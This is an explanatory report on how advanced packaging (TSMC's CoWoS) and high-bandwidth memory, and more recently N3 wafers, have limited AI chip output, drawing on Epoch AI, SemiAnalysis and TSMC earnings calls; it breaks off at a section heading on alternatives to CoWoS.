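# Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as limits on the growth of AI compute

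## What an AI chip is made of and where supply can run short

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. An accelerator is sold as one chip, but it is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data they need. Manufacturers join these pieces using advanced packaging, which connects dies so closely that they work almost as one chip.

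Very few companies can do any of this. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists TSMC of Taiwan as the maker of the logic and the packager of the finished chip, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States as the memory suppliers. A shortage at any of these steps holds back finished chips, and since 2023 the shortages have been in packaging and memory.

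Nvidia's H100 is a good example, partly because analysts still use it as their unit of computing power. Its logic die covers 814 square millimetres, and the five working stacks of HBM beside it hold 80 gigabytes (GB) in total, according to Nvidia's launch specifications (2022). The package has room for a sixth stack. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) explain in *AI Capacity Constraints*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that the sixth position can hold a blank piece of silicon only to stiffen the package.

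### Making the logic die

The die starts on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across on which a factory makes many dies at once. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the basic cycle, in which machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The factory repeats this over many layers, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them. The process takes hundreds of steps. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies and tests each one.

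TSMC's most advanced generations of this process, known in the industry as leading-edge nodes, are N5, N3 and N2. The H100 uses a version of N5 that TSMC adapted for Nvidia. Phone and PC processors use the same nodes, so AI chips share the supply of wafers with many other products.

An H100 die is about as large as a die can be. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which engineers call the reticle limit. Large dies are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and each one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates puts the share of good dies at advanced nodes at 50–85%, falling as the die grows. To allow for defects, the main version of the H100 uses only 132 of the full design's 144 processing blocks, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold.

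### Why the memory is stacked

It is hard to supply an AI chip with data as fast as the chip can process it. The H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, so the chip can do about 300 operations for every byte it receives. Part of the chip sits idle unless the software reuses each byte hundreds of times.

Text generation puts heavy demands on memory bandwidth. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a 70 GB model once, which limits a single conversation to about 48 tokens a second, however fast the logic die is. When the chip serves many users together, they can share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to fetch a separate record for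 each conversation. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) conclude in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits most use of large language models.

HBM gets its high bandwidth from a wide connection to the processor. Each stack's connection is 1,024 bits wide, against 64 bits for a module of DDR5, the standard memory of current PCs and servers. The H100's five stacks give it 5,120 data lines. At the same speed per line, it would take 80 DDR5 modules to provide the same bandwidth. The newer HBM4 standard doubles the width to 2,048 bits per stack, as the data-centre contractor Introl notes.

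High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The memory maker etches holes through the silicon and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafers thin, adds tiny solder bumps, and stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die that controls them. The vias take up area, so an HBM die stores fewer bits per square millimetre than a plain DRAM die.

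Stacking more layers also lowers yield. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work. Real yields are lower because small misalignments that are harmless in the lower layers can add up to a fault higher in the stack. SK Hynix melts the solder of a whole batch at once and then moulds resin around the dies, whereas Samsung and Micron press and heat the layers one at a time, which is slower. Introl puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025 at 62%, Micron's at 21% and Samsung's at 17%.

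Memory per chip has risen steeply, as Nvidia's own comparison of its recent generations shows:

| Chip | Logic dies | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| B300 | 2 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The H200 is a Hopper-generation chip like the H100, and its gain over the H100 comes from the memory around the die. The B300 has 288 GB of memory in eight stacks of twelve layers each. Its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia brought into production in 2026, also has 288 GB but uses HBM4, which raises its bandwidth to as much as 22 TB/s, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*.

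### Why the memory needs advanced packaging

More than a thousand wires must connect each memory stack to the logic die, and they can be only millimetres long, because longer wires would use more power and slow the data down. A printed circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, and neither can the organic base, or substrate, under an ordinary chip.

TSMC packages logic dies with HBM using CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, which is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, thin layers that carry wiring and do no computing. It sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer, cuts the wafer into separate packages, and mounts each package on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. When analysts count CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, they mean these interposer wafers, not the wafers the logic dies came from.

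In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives its maximum size as 3.3 times the reticle limit, or about 2,700 square millimetres. Silicon is poorly suited to larger interposers because the sheet is only about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so a larger one cracks or peels more easily, and a single defect can ruin the whole sheet.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the wiring is densest. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer, beneath the places where two dies exchange data, and runs coarser copper wiring through the rest. It has produced CoWoS-L in volume since 2024. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of the B200, identifies that chip as Nvidia's first to use CoWoS-L. Nvidia switched because the chip's dies and memory would nearly fill the largest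 CoWoS-S interposer. Two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of about 121 square millimetres each cover nearly 2,600 square millimetres, before counting the gaps between them.

The switch from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L lowered yields. Epoch AI estimates that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages work, while its cost study of the B200 assumed a range of 65% to 95% for CoWoS-L. TSMC cannot recover the parts of a failed package, so each failure also wastes working logic dies and memory.

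### The scarcest input sets the output

Each chip design needs its parts in fixed proportions. An H100 with four memory stacks is not four-fifths of an H100; it is an unfinished one. The number of chips that manufacturers can make in a given period is therefore:

**chips made = the smallest of (logic dies available ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging slots available)**

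Economists call the input that gives the smallest number the binding constraint.

Suppose the industry has 10,000 logic wafers, 1.5 million HBM stacks and 8,000 CoWoS wafers in one month, all for H100s. These supply figures are invented, but the per-chip figures follow Epoch AI's method where it gives them. About 60 dies of 814 square millimetres fit on a wafer, after Epoch's allowance of 3 millimetres of waste around the edge. A 60% yield, towards the low end of Epoch's range because the die is so large, leaves 36 good dies. Packages are larger than dies, so assume 30 fit on a CoWoS wafer and 97% of them are good.

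The logic wafers then supply enough dies for 360,000 chips, and there is enough memory for 300,000, but the packaging lines can take only 240,000. So TSMC starts 240,000 packages and finishes 232,800.

| Change in supply | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Chips finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 232,800 |
| Twice the logic wafers | 720,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 232,800 |
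| Twice the HBM | 360,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 | 232,800 |
| Twice the packaging | 360,000 | 300,000 | 480,000 | 291,000 |

Doubling the supply of logic wafers or memory adds no chips. Doubling the packaging adds only 25%, because memory runs out next. A new design can have the same effect as a change in supply. If Nvidia put eight stacks around this die instead of five, the original 1.5 million stacks would be enough for only 187,500 chips, and memory would become the binding constraint without any drop in its production.

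The formula simplifies the real market. The number of logic dies available for AI chips depends partly on how much Nvidia will pay compared with Apple, for instance, and manufacturers can store parts from one month to the next. The formula also counts every chip equally, though chips differ greatly in computing power.

To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. By Nvidia's figures, a B300 does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 does 2,000 trillion, so one B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. This measure can differ greatly from a simple count of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, had shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped had grown by about 65% from the previous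 quarter, while their total computing power had doubled.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. One H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at its peak 16-bit rate. Chips in real use fall well short of their peak. At 40% of peak, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Production takes months

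The three inputs go into a chip at different times. In its analysis of 2025 supply, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. For a chip that ships at the end of June, TSMC would make the logic die in early March and package it in early May. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a logic lag of 10 weeks, while its *FAQ* gives 12. Part of the gap may come from when the count starts, since the 10 weeks run from the day the wafer is finished and exclude its time in the factory. Both give 8 weeks for packaging.

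These lags affect any comparison of supply with sales. Epoch assigns about two-thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's chips, and about 77% of the logic, to the previous quarter. A new packaging line therefore doesn't increase sales until about two months after it opens, and only if the dies and memory are ready. Dies can at least be made early. In 2023 Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well ahead of need, and Patel, Xie and Wong say TSMC stored them almost finished until the packaging lines had room.

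## The argument that packaging and memory, not wafers, limit supply

In the worked example above, packaging held back output because the invented supply figures made it scarce. The claim that packaging and memory have held back real output, while logic wafers have not, rests on four premises:

1. Every AI chip needs logic, HBM and advanced packaging.
2. AI chips already take nearly all HBM and CoWoS capacity, so their designers have no other customers to outbid.
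3. AI chips take only a small share of leading-edge wafers, so their designers can get more by outbidding the makers of phone and PC processors.
4. New packaging and memory capacity takes a long time to build.

The larger the share of an input that AI chips already take, the less their use of it can grow without new capacity. If they take a share *s* and total supply stays fixed, their use can grow to at most 1/*s* times its present level, which would leave none for other buyers. Use could therefore grow by at most 11% if the share is 90%, but to more than eight times its present level if the share is 12%. The actual limit is lower because other buyers also have contracts and money.

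### Waiting wafers in 2023

In July 2023 Patel and colleagues had direct evidence that wafers were plentiful. Weak sales of PCs, phones and ordinary server chips had pushed the utilisation of TSMC's N5 lines below 70%, and Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers. Its H100 wafers sat in storage while the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024, so the hold-up must have come after the dies were made. The stockpile is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia got better prices for filling TSMC's idle lines and so had some reason to order early whatever the state of packaging.

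Packaging and memory had no such slack. AI already accounted for most of the demand for both, and the surge in GPU orders had used up the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. SK Hynix was the only company shipping large volumes of HBM3, the generation of memory in most H100s. TSMC had just opened a very large packaging plant, but most of its equipment had not yet arrived.

In an August 2024 study of how far training compute could grow by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would need only about 5% of N5 wafer capacity. A rough check supports this. At 36 good dies per wafer, 2 million H100s need about 56,000 wafers, or 2.5% of the 2.2 million a year that Epoch estimated for N5 and N3 together. Epoch wrote that packaging was slow to expand because a new plant needs complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. HBM was nearly sold out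 until 2026, and much of its growth came from factory space previously used for ordinary DRAM.

AI designers buy nearly all HBM, but they still compete indirectly with phone and PC makers for memory, because HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same factories. This complicates the claim that AI designers have nobody to outbid. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, another SemiAnalysis report, estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 will push this towards four times. By their figures, a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices in 2026 would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. At three to one, the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand, and the memory makers would still need equipment to stack it. By early 2026 ordinary DRAM had also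 become so expensive that it earned its makers about as much as HBM, which removed their usual reason to switch capacity to HBM.

### Who used what in 2025

Epoch AI later estimated the use of all three inputs. It started with the AI chip sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which it inferred largely from revenue and estimated prices, and added the components held in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then used each design's die size, yields and memory capacity to calculate the wafers, packaging and memory required. It compared these totals with world supply, allowing for production lags.

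| Input | How Epoch estimated world supply | Supply for 2025's chips | Share of the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (N5 and N3) | TSMC's revenue from these nodes divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | Micron's figures for the value of the market | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS | Analysts' year-end capacity figures, with the months between filled in | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

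Many of these quantities are uncertain, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew a random value for each yield, price and lag from a set range, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times to get a median and a 90% interval. This method can't correct an error that affects every draw, such as a capacity figure that all the analysts have wrong. But the logic share would come close to the other two only if TSMC had made several times fewer wafers than Epoch estimates.

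The explorer that Epoch AI launched in May 2026 breaks the figures down by quarter. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, and Epoch identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in that period. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%. Memory supply tightened as the packaging shortage eased, and in the second half of 2025 the four took nearly all the HBM. Their share of leading-edge logic was about 11% throughout.

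Epoch AI does not reconcile the 80–85% for CoWoS with its earlier figure of over 90%. Timing accounts for some of the difference, since the earlier figure covers all the chips of 2025, including those that TSMC packaged in the tight months around the turn of the year. Unlike the later estimate, the earlier one leaves out any components that Google and Amazon had in production, but this omission would lower its figure, so it cannot explain why the figure is higher. Epoch AI says the other 15–20% includes purchases by designers it does not track and errors in its own estimates, as well as any unused capacity.

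The four designers' share of the world's HBM can rise without memory becoming scarcer for them. In the last quarter of 2024, other buyers took about 38% of the supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of new US export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. The controls then shut those buyers out, and the four designers' share jumped partly as a result. On its own, the loss of those buyers would have left American designers with more memory to buy. They ran short because their own demand was growing so fast, with newer chips such as the B300 carrying much more memory each.

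### Signs of a shortage

Buying a large share of an input does not show that AI designers want more of it than they can get. Airlines, for example, buy almost all jet fuel even when there is a glut. Showing a shortage takes other evidence, such as prices, waiting times, or stocks of one part sitting unused for lack of another.

The queue for H100s and the stored wafers are evidence that packaging limited supply in 2023. For memory since 2025, the evidence comes from Epoch AI, which reports that all three suppliers are effectively sold out and that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. Customers who could buy enough memory would have little reason to make such an offer. Spending on HBM is weaker evidence. It accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in the four designers' component costs between 2024 and 2025,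 but each chip also held more memory, so spending would have risen even at constant prices.

TSMC's prices are a poor guide to scarcity because the company charges less than it could. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fourfold or fivefold price rise would put customers out of business, though he admitted to envying a memory company's gross margin of 86%. TSMC's own was 67.7%. When a supplier holds its prices down, the shortage shows up as waiting lists and rationing.

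It also means that AI designers cannot simply outbid Apple for wafers. Wei insists that TSMC does not favour any customer. Chiam and colleagues nevertheless find that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026, because they buy larger dies with more expensive packaging, account for most of TSMC's growth, and have multi-year computing commitments. Either way, AI designers have been getting more wafers, and by 2026 the question was how many more they could take from other customers.

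### The wafer shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis made the original case that wafers were plentiful. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that this was no longer true. They named N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI chips, if not the biggest, and memory as the next, and described CoWoS as "tight but easing".

The main cause was the move of AI chips to TSMC's N3 node. Until then most N3 wafers had gone into phones and PCs, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips used a version of N5. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to N3 or expanded production on it, as did the processors and networking chips used alongside them in data centres. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They add that TSMC was slow to prepare and that its investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

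Applying the 1/*s* rule to these estimates shows how little room is left:

| Input | AI's share | Most that AI's use could grow without new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| HBM and CoWoS, 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 90% | less than 1.1 times |
| N5 and N3 wafers, 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 12% | 8 times |
| N3 wafers, 2026 (Chiam and colleagues) | just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| N3 wafers, 2027 (Chiam and colleagues) | 86% | 1.2 times |

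The rows are not strictly comparable because Epoch counts only four designers' accelerators, across two nodes, while Chiam and colleagues count all AI-related silicon on one node. The single-node measure is more useful for a chip like Rubin, because a designer cannot move a finished N3 design to N5 without redoing much of the work.

In 2026, AI chip designers can still get some extra wafers by outbidding other buyers. Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers this year. If TSMC gave a quarter of those to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7s, provided there was enough memory and packaging. Phone demand may well weaken anyway, since expensive memory is raising handset prices. But AI chip designers can take these wafers from other buyers only once, and by 2027 those buyers will have just 14% of N3 output.

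Premise 3 would eventually fail if AI's use of leading-edge wafers kept growing faster than total output. Suppose AI's use doubles every year while total output grows by 25%. An initial share of 12% would rise to 19% after one year, 31% after two, 49% after three and 79% after four. In 2024, Epoch AI considered it plausible that GPUs would come to dominate TSMC's leading-edge nodes, and pointed out that Apple had taken about 90% of N3 output in 2023. Its main projection nevertheless assumed that data-centre GPUs would get around 20% of leading-edge wafers. By May 2026, Epoch too expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as chips moved to N3.

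TSMC's own actions support the diagnosis. On the company's January results call, Wei told investors that cloud companies had described "silicon from TSMC" as their bottleneck (TSMC, 2026). That phrase could cover packaging as well as wafers, since TSMC sells both, but the company's next step was to add wafer capacity. Although TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, Wei announced three more N3 factories in April (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October he added a fourth, according to 张's report *台积电法说会* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

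These factories also bear on premise 4. Wei says that each takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). For N5 and N3 wafer capacity combined, an analyst on the July call recalled a TSMC figure of 25% a year over the same period, and Wei replied only that the company's plans had since grown. New wafer capacity takes longer to add than new packaging capacity. Wafer supply looked easier to expand only while AI designers could take wafers from other buyers.

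### How tight packaging was in 2026

Wei's remarks in July are strong evidence that packaging still mattered. When an analyst asked him about EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, he answered, "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." The trade press attached the phrase "extremely tight" to these remarks. That phrase comes from the headline of Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, and is weaker than Wei's words in the transcript. Wei added that he welcomed Intel's capacity because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers, which implies that packaging was limiting how many wafers TSMC could sell.

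He had a reason to put it that way, since a company would rather describe a new competitor as a help with excess orders than as a threat. On the same call, he described the gap between demand and supply at 3 nanometres and below as "very big", so TSMC was reporting a shortage of both packaging and wafers.

Most other reports from 2026 agree that CoWoS was short, though they differ on whether the shortage was easing:

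- In March, the month of the SemiAnalysis report, Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, described "sustained" shortfalls in TSMC's CoWoS capacity that were sending work to outside packaging firms.
- In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had persisted, and that N3 had become even more constrained.
- In June, investors cited by the Taiwanese *Economic Daily News* put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year. TrendForce, which relayed the figure, expects the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027.
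- By August, a TSMC packaging executive was saying that the company had not fully met demand but was "getting very close", as TrendForce reported.
- In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three in short supply during the third quarter.

Estimates of the gap are somewhat suspect because they depend on what customers say they want. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast but not the total, saying "all the truth together is not a truth." Buyers who expect rationing have good reason to ask for more than they need.

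Forecasts of the gap have also been poor. In June 2025 DIGITIMES judged a CoWoS shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, partly because it expected US export restrictions to reduce sales to China. It projected that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. A year later the estimates had risen to between 120,000 and 140,000, but packaging was still short because demand had exceeded the forecast by even more.

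In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC has not confirmed this. An increase that large would be consistent with a continuing shortage, particularly because TSMC is reluctant to use its pricing power. It would also be consistent with higher costs, since Wei had complained in July about rising equipment prices, and delivery times for packaging tools had reached eight months.

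SemiAnalysis and Wei may both be right. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around its supply of N3 wafers, since idle packaging lines would waste money. If it plans well, both run at full capacity, and customers waiting for either one see it as the bottleneck. Expanding only one would then produce few extra chips. The constraint may also differ from chip to chip. Blackwell, which was still due to outsell Rubin in 2026, needs CoWoS and HBM but no N3 wafers for its logic dies, so packaging could hold back Blackwell while wafers held back Rubin. Packaging customers also have alternatives to TSMC that they lacked in 2023. Nvidia has used the American firm Amkor to package H200s for China, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB to varying degrees. N3 customers have no comparable alternative, because a design made for TSMC's process can't be manufactured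 on Samsung's or Intel's lines without years of preparation.

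## Plans to expand packaging and memory capacity

By the end of 2026, TSMC should have about nine times the CoWoS capacity it had three years earlier. The company does not publish its capacity, so every number below is an outside estimate. Epoch AI takes its year-end figures for 2023 to 2025 from TrendForce and the trade site SemiWiki. The later figures come from supply-chain reports in the trade press.

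| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | Analysts' estimates |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% | Analysts' estimates |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% | Analysts' estimates |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 86% | Supply-chain reports |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | at least 54% | Reported target |
| 2028 | 260,000 | up to 30% | Reported target |

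The growth rates use the middle of each range. In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI cited planned growth of 60% a year through 2026. At that rate, TSMC's capacity would have risen from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 by the end of 2025 and 59,000 by the end of 2026. It instead reached about 70,000 by the end of 2025, and its average growth over the three years comes to 108% a year.

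The figures for 2027 and 2028 are the least reliable. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) attributes the figure of 200,000 wafers to "market chatter". 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of DIGITIMES's reporting, adds that optimists expect a monthly capacity of 240,000 to 260,000 wafers by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives 260,000 by 2028, which may be the same plan with a later date.

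TSMC's own forecast was for capacity to grow 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. As a rough check, 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would then imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is believable given capacity of 13,000–16,000 at the end of 2023.

Each year after 2026, TSMC would still add capacity for 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, so growth would slow only in percentage terms. TSMC may raise its plans again. It originally planned for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网, and suppliers now expect it to pass 130,000.

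### Fewer chips per wafer, more computing power in each

Wafer counts measure packaging output imperfectly because packages keep getting larger. The earlier example assumed that a CoWoS wafer holds 30 H100 packages. Only about 16 B300 packages would fit, because each has to hold two large dies and eight memory stacks. But each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, so switching a packaging line from H100s to B300s would raise the computing power per wafer by a third, to the equivalent of 40 H100s. It would also nearly double the HBM needed per wafer, from 2,400 GB to 4,608 GB.

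According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was producing packages at five times the reticle limit and developing versions at nine and fourteen times. The largest would cover about 12,000 square millimetres. A wafer has enough area for five of them, but fewer would fit because rectangles leave gaps along the round edge. TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, to limit the cost of such large packages.

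Higher packaging yields also increase output. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that more than 98% of packages now work. If that holds for CoWoS-L, it is above the 65–95% that Epoch AI assumed for the B200. Raising the yield from 80% to 98% would give 22% more working packages from the same lines.

### The choice between HBM and ordinary DRAM

Memory makers can produce more HBM by building new lines or by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM. Switching is quicker, but at the three-to-one ratio described earlier, a maker gives up three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM. It therefore has to charge three times as much per bit of HBM to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and more to cover the cost of stacking.

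HBM4 takes more wafer capacity per bit than earlier HBM. If a bit of HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of standard DRAM, instead of three times, each wafer yields a quarter fewer bits of HBM, and makers need a third more wafers to keep output level. Nvidia and other customers also want HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second per data line, and Chiam and colleagues report that suppliers struggle to reach that speed at acceptable yields. Micron was behind its two rivals in March.

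Memory makers also have little reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM while the two are about equally profitable. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI chip designers will have to pay more than their current contract prices for any extra HBM. They think this will become clearer in 2027, when the next round of price talks ends.

Making more HBM would take wafers from ordinary DRAM, which AI companies also need. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin GPUs, comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin.

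### What the memory makers are building

SK Hynix said with its October 2026 results that it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. By then, customers had signed long-term contracts for over half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that the company's investment rose from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026.

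SK Hynix's supply contracts are better evidence of a lasting memory shortage than its forecast, because a company that sells memory has an interest in predicting one. SK Hynix has signed contracts, typically for five years, with 14 large customers, including the big cloud companies, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. Buyers are evidently worried enough about supply to plan five years ahead, though the flexible prices protect them if memory becomes cheaper.

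Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). It has begun work on a 46 trillion won ($34 billion) plant in Onyang, South Korea, that will stack and package HBM. About 40 trillion won of that is for equipment. The plant will have five production lines and should open in June 2028, a year earlier than first planned.

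Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, stresses that Onyang will not make DRAM dies, so it will raise HBM output only if Samsung's other factories supply enough dies to stack. Castellano expects new capacity from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to arrive in 2028 and 2029. SK Hynix plans to add some sooner, bringing its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site into full operation in 2027.

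These expansion plans will do little for buyers who need more memory in 2027. Memory makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by August 2026, according to Han (2026) in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*.

### TSMC's investment

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. It kept to the new figure in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei attributed the July increase mainly to demand but also to higher equipment prices, so not all of the extra money will go toward extra capacity.

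About 70–80% of the budget is for advanced wafer production. Packaging shares another 10–20%, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, with testing, mask making and other items. TSMC does not break this down further. Wei said that the company moves money to wherever a bottleneck appears, and that chip testers had recently run short.

Packaging capacity can therefore grow quickly on a small part of TSMC's budget, while most of the money goes into factories that take years to build. The main N3 and memory projects with announced dates are:

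| Company | Factory | Product | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X | HBM4 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| TSMC | Tainan, Taiwan | N3 wafers | Production from first half of 2027 |
| TSMC | Arizona, second factory | N3 wafers | Production from third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, first phase | Memory | Full operation in 2027 |
| TSMC | Tainan, additional factory | N3 wafers | Production from first half of 2028 |
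| Samsung | Onyang | HBM stacking | Opens June 2028 |
| TSMC | Japan, second factory | N3 wafers | Production in 2028 |

A new TSMC factory takes one to two years to reach full output, so the two N3 factories that start in 2028 will not reach it until 2029 or 2030. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for N2, the node after N3, during 2027. That should free some N3 wafers as phone makers move to N2.

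The longer-term plans are larger but vaguer. TSMC is building 13 wafer and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. In July it promised a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would pay for "four or more" factories, including packaging plants. He declined to give a schedule, saying it would depend on the market.

### What slows construction

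TSMC and the memory makers are short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and cannot install new equipment until they build more. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that this shortage would keep TSMC from fully meeting demand for two years. TSMC has been increasing output from its existing buildings by converting N5 equipment to N3 and moving some production steps to other factories. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15–20 billion and the wait at several years.

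Equipment supply is another difficulty. In July, packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among suppliers, some of whom feared they would deliver late. On that month's results call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion. In October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but said TSMC had planned for this with its suppliers well in advance.

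New wafer factories also depend on ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These print the finest patterns on leading-edge logic chips and the newest DRAM. ASML announced in July that it would expand its capacity for 2028, and an analyst on TSMC's call the next day asked whether rivals might buy up the extra machines. CoWoS wiring is coarse enough to be made without EUV, so a shortage of these machines would limit the production of logic and memory but not packaging.

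### Ways round CoWoS

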